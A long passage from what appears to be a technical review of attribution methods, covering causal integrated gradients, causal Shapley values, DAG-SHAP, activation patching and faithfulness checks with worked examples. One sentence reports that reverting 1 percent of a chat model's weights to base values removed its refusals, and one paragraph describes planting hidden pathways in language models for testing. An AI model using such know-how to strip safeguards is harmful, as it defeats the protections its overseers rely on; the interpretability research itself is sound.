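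| Baseline | Total to explain | IG: fertiliser, height | CIG: fertiliser, height |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 1) | 2 | 0, 2 | 2, 0 |
| (0, 0) | 3 | 0, 3 | 2, 1 |
| (0, 3) | 0 | 0, 0 | 2, −2 |

The baseline determines the total credit, and the causal graph determines which features receive it. If we use only the causal baseline, the total is 2, which is the effect of the fertiliser, but the credit goes to height. If we use only the causal graph, fertiliser is credited with its 2, but the total also includes 1 unit that comes from the seed and soil.

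Fertiliser gets 2 in every row only because everything here is linear. In a nonlinear model, its credit can depend on the baseline. If the score were the square of the height, removing the fertiliser would lower the score from 9 to 1, an effect of 8. CIG gives fertiliser exactly 8 from the baseline (0, 1), but from (0, 0) it gives fertiliser 6 and height 3.

The last row of the table is odd but makes sense. An unfertilised plant of height 3 must have had better seed or soil (U = 3), so the comparison adds fertiliser and removes some of that advantage. Height is the same in the baseline and the input, so IG would guarantee it zero credit, but CIG does not.

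CIG visits the same points as IG and differs only in how it divides credit among the features, although Michiels and colleagues describe it as routing the integration path along the causal graph. This matters when the causal equations are nonlinear. Suppose height were X1² + U and the score were again the height squared. For a plant at (1, 1) with U = 0, the correct baseline is (0, 0) and the fertiliser accounts for the whole score of 1. CIG gives fertiliser 4/3 and height −1/3, because the straight line passes through points such as (½, ½), although half the fertiliser would produce a height of only ¼. Following the curve (α, α²) instead would give the correct values of 1 and 0. A causal graph can therefore justify a curved path, a justification that a generative model's path generally lacks.

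### What it costs

The formula follows indirect effects for only one step. Suppose fertiliser raises soil nitrogen, nitrogen raises plant height, and the model uses only height. Fertiliser then gets no credit, because the only feature it directly causes is nitrogen, which the model doesn't use. Nitrogen gets fertiliser's share as well as its own. Adding a second step fixes this example. The paper gives a formula for any number of steps, but the published code handles at most two. The attributions add up to the right total in every version, so a completeness check wouldn't reveal that later steps were left out.

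The additive residual is also a strong assumption, because it rules out the garden where the seeds that do best with fertiliser do worst without it. In that garden, fertiliser added 4 to the height of the plant at (1, 4), but CIG would report the average effect, which is 2.

Hidden causes are a bigger problem. Michiels and colleagues say that the influence of an unrecorded common cause ends up in the residual, and so in the feature's direct part, but this holds only when the hidden cause is unrelated to the recorded parents. In the earlier garden example, where plants in good soil got more fertiliser, CIG would attribute 2 to fertiliser when its true effect was 1.

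When the graph included all of a feature's parents, the median error in the indirect effects was about 29 percent, whether or not the parents interacted. When one of two parents was missing, the median error was 74 to 79 percent, so omitting a parent increased the error much more than using the wrong type of equation did.

#### Credit for features the model never reads

IG satisfies the dummy axiom, which requires that a feature the model doesn't use gets zero credit. CIG deliberately drops this axiom so that fertiliser, which the model doesn't use, can get credit.

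An example from *cc-Shapley* shows why someone might accept the trade. A patient eats breakfast before a blood test for diabetes. The glucose reading G is 85, plus 0.4 for each of the C grams of carbohydrate eaten, plus 40 if the patient has diabetes, plus noise. A sensible model would correct for the breakfast, with a score such as G − 0.4·C. Ignoring noise, a healthy person who ate 60 grams has a reading of 109, and a diabetic who ate 110 grams has a reading of 169. The score rises by 40 from the first to the second. IG gives the reading +60 and the breakfast −20, as if a large breakfast protected against diabetes. CIG transfers the 20 points of glucose caused by the extra carbohydrate from the reading to the breakfast, so the reading gets 40 and the breakfast gets 0.

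This describes the patient better but the model worse, because the model does use the breakfast. For the plant with baseline (0, 1), CIG gives all the credit to a feature the model doesn't use and none to the only one it does. A method that behaves like this would mislead anyone checking whether a lending model uses an applicant's sex. Michiels and colleagues agree that CIG isn't meant for debugging a model.

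Reporting the two parts separately helps somewhat. The direct part is always zero for a feature the model never reads, but it can also be zero for a feature the model does read, as with the plant's height.

### Three experiments

The first experiment used synthetic data with 100 to 1,000 features and random causal graphs at most two steps deep. Michiels and colleagues trained a linear model to predict a target that was a weighted sum of a fifth of the features, plus noise. Because they knew the true equations, they could use do-calculus, the standard rules for reasoning about interventions, to work out each feature's total effect on the model's output. They then compared each method's ranking of the features with the ranking by total effect.

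CIG ranked features without parents almost perfectly. Causal Shapley values, the method of Heskes and colleagues, were slightly less accurate, and IG was far worse. CIG and causal Shapley values used the true equations in the main test, but CIG did almost as well with equations learned from the data.

CIG also ranked first across all the features, though this comparison is harder to interpret. Cutting the plant's height from 3 to 0 would lower the score by 3, and removing the fertiliser would lower it by 2. These effects add up to 5, so attributions that sum to the score of 3 can't match both. CIG from (0, 0) also reverses their order, giving 2 to fertiliser and 1 to height. CIG does best on root causes because it moves credit towards them.

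CIG took minutes where the Shapley methods took hours. The computation it needs grows at worst with the square of the number of features, as does that of the sampled version of causal Shapley values tested in the paper. The paper instead compares CIG's growth rate with that of exact Shapley values, which is exponential. CIG's real advantages over the sampled version are that it doesn't rely on random sampling and that its computation grows only in proportion to the number of features when the graph is sparse.

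#### Simulated genes

The second experiment used Dyngen, a program that simulates gene activity in developing cells. Each of five simulated datasets had 10,000 cells and 2,548 genes, including 48 transcription factors, which switch other genes on or off. A neural network learned to predict how far each cell had developed. The experiment then scored attribution methods on how well they identified the "backbone" transcription factors that drive the simulation, with 0 for a random ranking and 100 for a perfect one.

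The best version of CIG, with flexible equations and two-step effects, scored 97.8. It beat all seven existing methods in the comparison, which left out causal Shapley values because they were too slow.

CIG had an advantage because it received the simulator's true network, and the backbone factors are the main regulators in that network. Any method that moved credit upstream would probably do well. Michiels and colleagues therefore looked separately at cells going through each of six transitions, because different factors control different transitions. CIG ranked the controlling factors significantly above other genes in all six. DeepSHAP, a fast approximation to Shapley values for neural networks, did so in two, and IG in none. So CIG's rankings depend on the cell as well as on the graph. A ranking based on the graph alone, such as the number of genes downstream of each factor, would have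 been a useful control.

They also deliberately damaged the graph. The table shows the scores after changes to the part of the network containing the backbone factors.

| Change to the arrows | 25% | 50% | 75% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Removed | 93.3 | 89.5 | 70.4 |
| Reversed | 78.6 | 61.8 | 50.7 |
| False arrows added | 96.4 | 95.4 | 93.9 |

Reversing a quarter of the arrows did more harm than removing half of them. Adding false arrows hardly mattered, probably because the genes they connected were unrelated, so the regression slopes were near zero. But if two features share a hidden cause, the regression will show a strong relationship between them, and CIG will pass credit along an arrow that shouldn't exist. People who draw causal graphs by hand are more likely to make this kind of mistake than to connect two features at random.

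#### Real blood cells

The third experiment used real blood cells from eight lupus patients. Some of the cells had received interferon-β, a protein that triggers the body's defences against viruses, and a network learned to tell which ones. The data covered 6,941 genes, and nobody knows their true causal graph. Michiels and colleagues took an approximate one from OmniPath, a database of published findings. They dropped the weakest evidence and then removed another 3.3 percent of the arrows to eliminate loops, which CIG can't handle. The resulting graph connected only 3,792 of the genes. For the rest, almost half of the total, CIG was the same as IG.

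To judge the results, they used a second method, SCENIC, to identify transcription factors whose activity had changed in response to interferon. CIG ranked these factors above other genes with an enrichment score two to three times that of DeepSHAP or IG. But this compared them with all other genes, most of which aren't transcription factors. Comparing the responsive factors with unresponsive ones would better show whether CIG had found the right regulators or ranked regulators highly in general.

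CIG did worse on another test. Between 34 and 52 percent of its top ten genes for each cell type had changed their activity significantly after the interferon, compared with 94 to 100 percent for DeepSHAP and IG. Michiels and colleagues explain that the regulators at the top of a response often change little themselves. This is plausible, but a method that promoted the wrong regulators would produce the same pattern. They recommend treating the top genes as candidates for laboratory experiments, which seems right.

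Fitting the equations took 1.8 hours, and explaining 5,090 cells took another 2 hours, or about 1.4 seconds per cell. Causal expected gradients (CEG), the version that averages over many baselines, took 18.8 hours in total on the simulated genes with 100 baselines, compared with 29 minutes for CIG. With the same total number of steps, CEG was also less accurate than CIG on the synthetic data, because it had to divide 100 steps among 10 baselines. CIG needs many steps on each path because it estimates how the residual changes from one step to the next.

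### Causal Shapley values

Heskes and colleagues value each set S of revealed features by the model's average output after an intervention that sets those features in the world:

v(S) = E[f(X) | do(X_S = x_S)]

This requires a way to sample the features not yet revealed, but it doesn't require additive residuals. A rough causal order, such as season before weather, can replace the full causal graph if the user also says whether features at the same level influence each other or share a common cause.

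In the plant example, take a single reference plant with X1 = 0 and U = 0. Revealing the fertiliser first raises the expected score from 0 to 2, and then revealing the height raises it to 3. In the other order, height adds 3 and fertiliser adds nothing. Averaging the two orders gives fertiliser 1 and height 2, so the fertiliser's effect of 2 is split evenly between them. *A Computationally Feasible Framework for Causal Probabilistic Explanation* (2026) has a similar example, in which a cause and the feature it acts through get 0.25 each.

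An asymmetric version uses only orders in which causes come before their effects. It credits fertiliser with 2 and height with 1, the same as CIG from (0, 0). Heskes and colleagues think the choice depends on context. When events happen in a clear order, people tend to blame the root cause, which favours the asymmetric version. In other cases people seem to imagine several scenarios, which favours averaging.

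They also tried both versions on real bike rental data, for an October day and a December day with the same temperature. The model predicted 6,117 rentals for the October day and 6,241 for the December day. The asymmetric version attributed these predictions mainly to season, and the symmetric one to both season and temperature.

A serious weakness of the asymmetric version is that adding an arrow of zero strength can change the credits. Suppose a model outputs 1 when two independent coins differ and 0 when they match. If the coins differ, each gets a credit of ¼. Adding such an arrow from the first coin to the second changes the credits to 0 and ½, although neither the coins nor the model has changed. CIG avoids this problem because an arrow with a slope of zero passes no credit.

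### Intervening on arrows

Credit can also go to the arrows of the causal graph instead of the features. *Shapley Flow* (Wang, Wiens and Lundberg, 2020) did this first, to show how influence travels through the whole graph. *Feature Attribution in Directed Acyclic Graphs Using Edge Intervention* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2026) intervenes on one arrow at a time. Its method, DAG-SHAP, can set the fertiliser to 1 when working out the plant's height while keeping it at 0 in the model's direct input. DAG-SHAP switches on the arrows in every order that puts the arrows into a feature before the arrows out of it, averages the change each arrow makes, and gives each feature the credit from its outgoing arrows.

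For the model that reads only height, this gives the same answer as the asymmetric Shapley values. The methods give different answers when a model reads both features and those features interact. The table adds a model that multiplies fertiliser by height. Both models output 3 for the plant and 0 for the reference plant.

| Method | Score = height: fertiliser, height | Score = fertiliser × height: fertiliser, height |
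|---|---|---|
| IG | 0, 3 | 1.5, 1.5 |
| CIG | 2, 1 | 2.5, 0.5 |
| Causal Shapley, symmetric | 1, 2 | 2.5, 0.5 |
| Causal Shapley, asymmetric | 2, 1 | 2, 1 |
| DAG-SHAP | 2, 1 | 2.33, 0.67 |

All the causal methods use the same graph and equation but assign credit differently. In the second model, the score depends on having both features, and each method has its own rule for dividing the features' joint effect. Knowing more about the garden wouldn't tell us which rule is right.

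Sun and colleagues argue that only DAG-SHAP has all four properties they think a causal attribution needs. One is that when a cause's direct influence on the model combines with the influence of its effects, the cause should be able to share credit for the joint result. The asymmetric version prevents this by always revealing the cause first. The requirement is reasonable, but their main worked example supports the method less well than they think. The model is max(X1, X2), where X2 is X1 plus a background factor, and the input is (1, 2). They report credits of 3/2 for X1 and ½ for X2, and say that X1 should get more. Their calculation starts from an output of 0, as if the background factors were 0, and then draws those factors at random. The features tie if the factors are treated the same way throughout, with each feature getting a credit of 1 when the factors stay at 0 and ½ when they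 are drawn at random.

Their experiments have a similar weakness. On synthetic data, DAG-SHAP's average error was 6.84, compared with 19.80 for the next best method and 58.75 for symmetric causal Shapley values. But they computed the "true" attributions by splitting each cause into a separate copy for each of its arrows and applying asymmetric Shapley values to the copies. This is nearly the same as DAG-SHAP, so the low error mainly shows that the two calculations agree. DAG-SHAP also requires a lot of computation. With 100 features and 200 arrows, explaining one case took 57.5 seconds on 128 processor threads.

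### Training the causal links into the network

Reddy, Bachu and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Learning and Explaining Indirect Causal Effects in Neural Networks*, add connections among the model's inputs that follow a known causal graph, and train them together with the rest of the network. The network trains on the real features in one phase and on values predicted from each feature's causes in the other, with a penalty for predictions far from the real values. Because the connections have to be trained with the network, the method can't explain a network that someone else has already trained.

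It also computes average direct and indirect effects instead of dividing one output among the features. The indirect effect of a feature is the change in output when only the features it causes respond. On a small synthetic dataset, its average error in estimating total effects was 0.06, compared with 0.11 for IG and 0.26 for causal Shapley values. The comparison isn't quite fair to the other two, because their credits have to add up to a fixed total and so can't all equal the total effects.

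Reddy and colleagues describe the total effect as the sum of the direct and indirect effects, but this fails when features interact. In the model that multiplies fertiliser by height, removing the fertiliser from the plant at (1, 3) takes the score from 3 to 0, a total effect of 3. The direct effect of adding it back, with height held at 1, is 1. The indirect effect is 0, because a taller plant still scores 0 when the fertiliser input is 0. The remaining 2 comes from the interaction between fertiliser and height. CIG from (0, 1) gives a direct part of 2 and an indirect part of 1, which add up to 3, but both include a share of the interaction, so they aren't the direct and indirect effects that a causal analysis would report.

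## Using counterfactual inputs to attribute inside a network

A causal baseline for a plant or a patient depends on a model of the world that nobody can fully check. Explaining how a network's internal parts produce its output does not require such a model, because the network is its own causal model. Anyone with the weights knows every equation, and the input determines every internal value, so there are no background factors to infer. Researchers can change one internal value and run the network to compute the consequences.

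Activation patching is the usual way to do this. It needs an input and a slightly changed version of it:

1. Run the network on the original input and record the output.
2. Run it on the changed input and save the internal values, called activations.
3. Run the original again, but replace one component's activation with the saved one.
4. Let the later components respond, and measure how far the output moves.

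*Have Faith in Faithfulness* (Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov, 2024) uses prompts such as "The keys on the cabinet", which a language model should continue with "are". Changing "keys" to "key" makes "is" the correct continuation. If replacing one component's activation with its value on the changed prompt moves the model from "are" towards "is", that component helps the model distinguish plural subjects from singular ones.

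The network produces the baseline state itself, so researchers don't have to generate it separately or check its accuracy. *MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025) cites this as an advantage over adding noise or setting activations to a constant, which can give a component a value it would never otherwise take.

A counterfactual baseline can also reveal differences that a baseline of zeros hides. In the small network that adds 3, 4, 5 and 2, integrated gradients (IG) gave both hidden neurons a score of 7, although one computes 3 + 4 and the other 5 + 2. If we change the first number to 1, the first neuron drops to 5 and the second stays at 7. Patching the first neuron lowers the output from 14 to 12, and patching the second leaves it unchanged. IG from this baseline would also distinguish the neurons, giving the first a credit of 2 and the second 0.

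Atticus Geiger and colleagues use patching to test a complete hypothesis about how a network computes its output. Suppose a network adds 1, 2 and 3, and we think one activation stores 1 + 2. Replacing it with the same activation from a run on 4, 5 and 6 should change the output from 6 to 4 + 5 + 3 = 12. If predictions like this hold for every pair of inputs, the activation plays the role of the sum of the first two numbers.

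### Estimating patches with gradients

Exact patching is slow because every component needs its own run. GPT-2 small, an early language model that researchers still use for this work, has 32,491 connections between components. Attribution patching estimates all the effects from one run on each input and one gradient calculation:

(a′ − a) × ∂L/∂a

Here a is the activation on the original input, a′ is the activation on the changed input, and L is the output measure. The slope comes from the original run. Edge attribution patching (EAP) applies the same idea to connections and multiplies the change in the sender's activation by the slope for the receiver's input. The integrated version averages the slope over points between the two inputs. This is IG with the changed input as the baseline and the sign reversed.

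Suppose L = a², where a is 1 on the original input and 3 on the changed one. Patching raises L by 8, from 1 to 9. The slope at a = 1 is 2 and a changes by 2, so the first-order estimate is 2 × 2 = 4, half the true effect. Between 1 and 3 the slope rises from 2 to 6 and averages 4, so the integrated estimate is 2 × 4 = 8.

The result is different when two activations interact. Let L = a₁ · a₂, with (1, 1) on the original input and (3, 3) on the changed one. Patching either activation alone raises L from 1 to 3, a change of 2. The first-order estimate is also 2, because each slope is 1 at the original input. IG moves both activations together, so each slope averages 2 and each activation gets a credit of 4. These credits add up to 8, the change in L when both activations are patched, but each is twice the change from patching that activation alone.

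Hanna and colleagues combined the two ideas in EAP-IG, which averages the slopes over blends of the two prompts' embeddings, the numbers that represent the words. This takes little compute, but the activations inside the network may not change evenly as the embeddings do, so completeness no longer holds exactly. For example, if an embedding x moves evenly from 1 to √3 and an activation is a = x², the estimated change in L = a² is about 7.6, while the actual change is 8.

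Five blends were enough in practice, whereas IG on images usually needs at least 20. Hanna and colleagues suggest this is because two similar prompts produce much closer activations than a photograph and a black image do. Averaging the gradients at the two endpoints worked about as well on five of their six tasks.

To compare the methods, they used the scores to pick out circuits, small sets of connections meant to perform a task on their own. They gave every connection outside the circuit its activation from the changed prompt and measured how much of the model's performance remained. EAP-IG circuits matched or beat EAP circuits on all six tasks. The difference was large for verb agreement, where EAP undervalued an essential connection near the input and its circuits failed until they had 1,000 connections. But on the task of completing a sentence with the right name, circuits from both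 methods levelled off at about 60% of the model's performance, while circuits from exact patching passed 80%.

### Matching the baseline to the intervention

In a small enough network, researchers can patch every component and check attributions against the results. Dhawan did this in *FlyHack* (October 2026) for flyvis, a model of the fruit fly's visual system with wiring based on a map of the fly's brain. The model has 604 classes of connection, one for each pair of cell types that connect. Dhawan intervened on every class in ten trained versions of the model and measured two behaviours: the model's motion output for moving stripes, and its reversed motion output when the stripes also swap light and dark at each step.

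Dhawan compared several ways to replace a connection's current. Zero replacement sets it to zero. Held-out-mean replacement uses the connection's average current during films of motion in other directions. Counterfactual replacement uses the connection's frame-by-frame current from the other behaviour's film.

The choice of replacement value can reverse the ranking of two connections. Suppose one connection carries a current of 10 on every input, while another carries 2 during this film and 0 on average. If each unit of current adds 1 to the output, replacing the current with zero lowers the output by 10 for the first connection and 2 for the second. Replacing it with its mean lowers the output by 0 and 2. A score that multiplies the slope by the whole current gives 10 and 2, which is correct only for zero replacement. To be correct for both, the score must multiply the slope by the current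 minus its replacement.

The table shows the rank correlation between each method's scores and the exact effects, with the two behaviours separated by a comma.

| Method and replacement tested | Scores built for zero replacement | Scores built for the replacement tested |
|---|---|---|
| EAP, held-out mean | 0.190, 0.062 | 0.884, 0.860 |
| EAP, counterfactual | 0.279, −0.033 | 0.813, 0.762 |
| IG, held-out mean | 0.122, 0.007 | 0.565, 0.385 |
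| IG, counterfactual | 0.218, −0.061 | 0.638, 0.118 |

Averaged over both behaviours, matching raised EAP's correlation for held-out-mean replacement from 0.126 to 0.872. The improvement for counterfactual replacement was nearly as large. IG improved less, and for the second behaviour its matched counterfactual scores were still almost useless for ranking. The product example suggests that this is because Dhawan's version of IG changes all 604 classes together, while the answer key changes one at a time, which is closer to what first-order EAP estimates. Hanna and colleagues judged circuits by replacing thousands of connections at once, which may partly explain why integration helped them more.

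The mismatch affected the top of the ranking much less. For held-out-mean replacement, the top 20 from matched EAP included about 13 of the 20 most important classes, compared with about 10 for scores built for zero replacement. Under counterfactual replacement, the figures were about 11 and 10. The choice of baseline therefore matters fairly little for producing a shortlist, but it does matter for estimating the size of each effect.

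The same mismatch occurs with pixels, which is why tests that fill removed pixels with grey favour averaged noise over counterfactual baselines.

Dhawan also found that a replacement can give a misleadingly good result. Replacing each removed connection's current with its own average from the film under test produced tiny circuits, typically of four or five classes, that reproduced the behaviour in 16 of 20 cases. But only three of those circuits contained any path from the model's light sensors to its output. The replacement currents had supplied the answer from outside the circuit. A generated baseline that keeps traces of the disease could cause a related problem, though it would hide evidence.

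### Results in language models

Mueller and colleagues built the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (MIB) to compare methods on several language models and tasks. They keep larger and larger shares of a network's connections, replace the rest with activations from a changed prompt, and measure how far the resulting behaviour is from the full network's. The table shows some of these distances, where 0 is perfect.

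| Method and replacement | Names, GPT-2 small | Names, Qwen-2.5 0.5B | Multiple choice, Qwen-2.5 0.5B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random ranking | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.73 |
| Exact patching, changed prompt | 0.02 | 0.49 | 0.36 |
| EAP, average activation | 0.29 | 0.18 | 0.21 |
| EAP, changed prompt | 0.03 | 0.15 | 0.07 |
| EAP-IG on inputs, changed prompt | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.08 |

EAP-IG did best on average across the benchmark. The changed prompt also did better than the average activation, but Mueller and colleagues expected this, because the test also replaces connections with activations from a changed prompt. In a network they had trained to contain a known circuit, the average activation identified the right connections slightly better, scoring 0.78 against 0.73, where 1 is perfect. So the changed prompt did better on the benchmark partly because it matched the test, as in the fly model, and these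 results don't show that counterfactual replacements are always best.

Surprisingly, exact patching did much worse than its own approximation on Qwen-2.5. Mueller and colleagues had to use fewer examples for exact patching because it is slow. They also point out that it tests each connection separately, and separate effects may not predict what happens when many connections change together. In the fly model, even when classes were ranked by their exact effects, it took a median of 320 of the 604 to reproduce the behaviour with the rest set to zero.

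Several later methods keep the EAP formula but compute the gradient differently. *Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation* (2025) does this to try to account for interactions, and *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) reports good results on MIB with another replacement for the ordinary gradient.

Arora, Acharya and colleagues (2026), in *Matryoshka Attribution*, instead learn the ranking directly. Their September 2026 method gives each component a score s, draws a random budget k at every training step, and converts the scores into weights:

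weight = σ(s + c), with c chosen so that the weights add up to k

σ is a function that squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. With a budget of 2, four components with scores of 3, 1, −1 and −3 get weights of 0.95, 0.73, 0.27 and 0.05. A component with a weight of 0.73 keeps 73 percent of its own activation and takes 27 percent from the changed prompt. Training then adjusts the scores so that the network keeps its original answer. Because the budget keeps changing, the scores have to work for circuits of every size, each nested in the next like a Russian doll.

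Under simple gradient descent, the expected result of the first training step is a form of IG that weights some parts of the path more than others. Further training can also account for how components perform in combination, which IG does not.

The method leads the MIB leaderboard with an average score of 5.6, compared with 1.95 for the next entry. A circuit that matched the full network at every size would score about 1, so a score of 5.6 means that the learned circuits favour the right answer far more strongly than the network does. These circuits help find the components that promote an answer but leave out those that suppress it, so they don't fully describe what the network does. Arora and colleagues acknowledge that the leaderboard's measure is unbounded and gives too much weight to large circuits. They add a measure that counts only how often the right answer wins and gives more weight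 to small circuits, and their method also does well on it.

They also used an earlier version of a network as the baseline. Meta made the chat model Llama 3.1 8B Instruct by training a base model further. Returning 1 percent of the chat model's weights to their base-model values was enough to stop it from refusing requests while preserving its other abilities.

### Choosing the changed prompt

Someone still has to decide what to change in the input, and Mueller and colleagues say that this choice largely defines the task. As with medical scans, the baseline can be neutral or opposite. In one example prompt, Mary and John go to a store and John gives a drink to someone. The correct answer is "Mary", and GPT-2 small scores "Mary" higher than "John" by an average of 3.80 in logits, the raw scores it gives to words. When Hanna and colleagues replace the second "John" with a new name, the difference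 falls to 0.03, which is almost neutral and leaves a change of 3.77 to explain. In their task about capital cities, they replace one capital with another, and the difference goes from 6.12 in favour of the original country to 6.72 in favour of the other, which leaves a change of 12.84 to explain.

The changed prompt also determines which components can be detected. In *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026) tested two kinds of change on the same name task. GPT-2 small has 144 attention heads, which move information between words. When the changed prompt used three different names, so that no name appeared twice, all four "induction heads" in the published circuit ranked among the 26 most important heads, and one ranked second. When the change only swapped the two names, all four dropped out of the top 26. A swap leaves a repeated name in both prompts,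 so heads that help detect repetition probably have less to contribute. Similarly, the hospital's marker gets no credit when it appears on both the scan and its baseline.

The effect isn't always so large. *Induction Meets Biology* (2026) compares several ways of changing protein sequences for a model that detects repeats in them. All led to the same core mechanism, though some led to smaller circuits.

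### Effects that appear only jointly

Patching can run in either direction. Noising puts an activation from the changed prompt into the original run, and denoising does the reverse. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) describes noising as a test of whether a component is necessary and denoising as a test of whether it is sufficient. For L = a₁ · a₂, noising one activation changes L by 2, from 1 to 3, while denoising it changes L by 6, from 9 to 3. The gap of 4 is the interaction:

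L(3, 3) − L(3, 1) − L(1, 3) + L(1, 1) = 9 − 3 − 3 + 1 = 4

IG's credit of 4 is halfway between the two patching effects, so more than one answer is reasonable even with an exact baseline and a fully known causal model.

Vaidyanathan and colleagues show that such gaps can be large. One "name mover" head copies the right name to the output. Restoring it in the changed run raised the logit difference by 2.575, more than any other head did, but removing it from the original run lowered the difference by only 0.294. Ranking by removal alone would put it twelfth. Replacing all 144 heads lowered the difference by 3.68, less than the 4.75 drop from replacing only the 26 in the published circuit. The other 118 heads raise the difference while the circuit is working but push towards the wrong name when it isn't.

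The interaction between a component and the rest of the network is provably no larger than the product of the distance the component moves, the distance everything else moves, and the greatest curvature of the output. This is a good reason to change the prompt as little as possible. With one word changed from singular to plural, noising and denoising ranked the heads almost identically, with a correlation of 0.996. With three different names, the correlation was 0.509. Swapping the two names instead raised it to 0.919, but that swap also hid the induction heads, so a closer baseline can give clearer attributions for fewer components.

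Some interactions are small. *What Can Activation Patching Actually Establish?* (Kadu, Kalyanasundaram and Krishnan, 2026) measured the four-term quantity above for pairs of heads in the name circuit, setting the outputs of a name mover and of a head that normally guides it. Changing the guiding head typically altered the name mover's effect by only 2.62 percent, although the largest deviation in a typical run was 17.4 percent. A preregistered repeat on 24 new prompts also found small interactions. These results don't contradict the larger gaps, because the study tested one pair at a time and fixed the name mover's output. The guiding head acts mainly by influencing that output, and the test deliberately excludes this influence.

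### States that no prompt produces

A patched network combines one activation from the changed prompt with everything else from the original. Each value occurs naturally on its own prompt, but there may be no prompt that produces them together. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) finds that many kinds of intervention push networks outside their normal range of states. The output might then change for reasons that never apply in ordinary use.

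Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, tested this by planting hidden pathways in four language models. The pathways are inactive on every test prompt but can respond when an intervention creates an unusual state. By switching them off, Liu and Chen could tell which interventions had produced the expected answer through a planted pathway. Measuring how far the altered activation was from natural ones didn't identify these cases. On a task about pronouns, two standard distance measures scored between 0.21 and 0.46, where 0.5 is chance, so the misleading interventions tended to produce activations closer to natural ones than the other interventions did.

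A check further along the network worked better. Liu and Chen restricted later neurons to the ranges those neurons have in natural runs with the same answer, and measured how much of the decision disappeared. The check scored at least 0.82 when individual neurons were outside their usual ranges, but was much less reliable when only the combination of values was unusual.

In unmodified GPT-2 and Pythia models, at most 0.8 percent of successful interventions depended on neurons outside their normal ranges. In Qwen2.5-7B, about 30 percent did for one kind of intervention on verb agreement. That intervention came from an optimised search that was not allowed to use the model's normal signal, so ordinary patching is probably less prone to the problem.

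IG on images has a similar weakness, because a blend of a diseased scan and its healthy counterfactual may not match any possible patient, even if both scans look real. The network may respond abnormally to these blends, and checking that the baseline is realistic wouldn't reveal this. Restricting later neurons to their natural ranges along the path and seeing whether the attributions change might reveal it.

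## Testing whether the explanation is faithful

Suppose a model for reading chest X-rays computes the log-odds of disease, or logit, as

logit = 1·lesion + 3·hospital tag

A patient's scan has both the lesion and the tag, so the input is (1, 1) and the logit is 4. One generator removes only the lesion, and integrated gradients (IG) from this baseline, (0, 1), gives attributions of (1, 0). Another generator also removes the tag, and the attributions from (0, 0) are (1, 3). Both results are correct for their baselines, but only the second shows that the model relies mainly on the tag.

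If we measure how much of the credit falls inside a radiologist's outline of the lesion, the first map scores 100 percent and the second 25 percent. The first map reveals less but scores higher because overlap, the measure used for most of the medical results, reflects plausibility.

Deletion scores don't show conclusively whether the explanation is faithful either, because they depend on what replaces the removed features. The score here is the average logit as features are removed, and lower is better.

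| Measure | Map (1, 0) | Map (1, 3) | Better map |
|---|---|---|---|
| Credit inside the lesion outline | 100% | 25% | (1, 0) |
| Deletion, replacing features with 0 | 2.33 | 1.67 | (1, 3) |
| Deletion, replacing features with their values in (0, 1) | 3.33 | 3.67 | (1, 0) |

The second and third rows use the same model and maps. In the second row, with the map (1, 3), the tag is removed first and the logit goes from 4 to 1 to 0. With the map (1, 0), the lesion is removed first and the logit goes from 4 to 3 to 0. In the third row, "removing" the tag leaves it in place, so the first step with the map (1, 3) doesn't change the logit.

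### Five checks, in order

No single score can show that an explanation is faithful, so it makes sense to run several checks that fail for different reasons. The checks below are ordered roughly from least to most demanding.

| Check | Sign of trouble | Likely meaning |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Run the model on the baseline, and look at the baseline | The prediction is not the intended one, or the image looks wrong | The generator left some of the disease in, or the model uses something the baseline keeps |
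| 2. Set high-scoring features to their baseline values | The output changes by much more or less than the scores | Features interact, or the scores reflect slopes along the path that don't matter at the input |
| 3. Randomise the model's weights and recompute the map | The map hardly changes | The input or the baseline determines the map more than the model does |
| 4. Plant a shortcut that the model has to use | The shortcut gets little credit | The baseline keeps the shortcut, or the attribution method misses it |
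| 5. Repeat with other generators, other patients' baselines and several samples | The map depends on the generator, or another patient's baseline works just as well | The map describes the generator, or resemblance to the patient isn't what helps |

The first check is enough to reveal the problem in the example. At the baseline (0, 1) the logit is 3, so the model still gives a 95 percent probability of disease after the lesion has gone. Either the generator failed to remove all of the disease or the model is using something other than the disease, and a radiologist can probably tell which by looking at the baseline.

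The disease accounts for only 1 of the 4 points. Pushing the generator until the model's output falls would be a mistake, because (0, 0) no longer shows this patient without the disease. A prediction that does not change can be a finding about the model, provided that the generator has passed its own tests of composition, effectiveness and reversibility.

### Comparing the scores with interventions

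*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) gives a testable definition of faithfulness. An attribution is faithful for a given family of interventions if its scores predict the effects of those interventions within a stated tolerance, and if training prepared the model for the altered inputs. For example, masking a word is a fair test only if the model saw masked words in training.

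With the baseline (0, 0), the scores in the lesion example predict the effects of the interventions exactly. Setting the tag to 0 lowers the logit by 3, which matches its score. But the scores from the baseline (0, 1) also pass if the check only sets features to their baseline values. Setting the lesion to its baseline value lowers the logit by 1, and setting the tag to its baseline value changes nothing, both as predicted. The check must therefore also change some features that the baseline leaves unchanged. Setting the tag to 0 lowers the logit by 3, although its score with this baseline is 0.

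Testing features one at a time and then together can help explain a mismatch between their scores and their measured effects. In the product example from the first section, f = x₁ · x₂ at (2, 3), IG from (0, 0) gave each feature a score of 3. Setting either feature to 0 lowers the output by 6, twice that feature's score. Setting both to 0 also lowers it by 6, which matches the sum of the two scores. This pattern suggests an interaction between the features rather than a calculation error.

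The sign of an effect needs to be tested separately from its size. *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (2026) scored 116 internal features of a language model, then altered the features to measure their effects. The size of the IG scores correlated modestly with the size of the effects (0.26 to 0.28). In the linear version of the test, the scores' correlation with the direction of the effects was −0.05, compared with 0.41 for the plain weights of a linear classifier. The IG scores in this test therefore gave some indication of which features mattered but almost none of whether they raised or lowered the output.

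### Deletion and insertion scores

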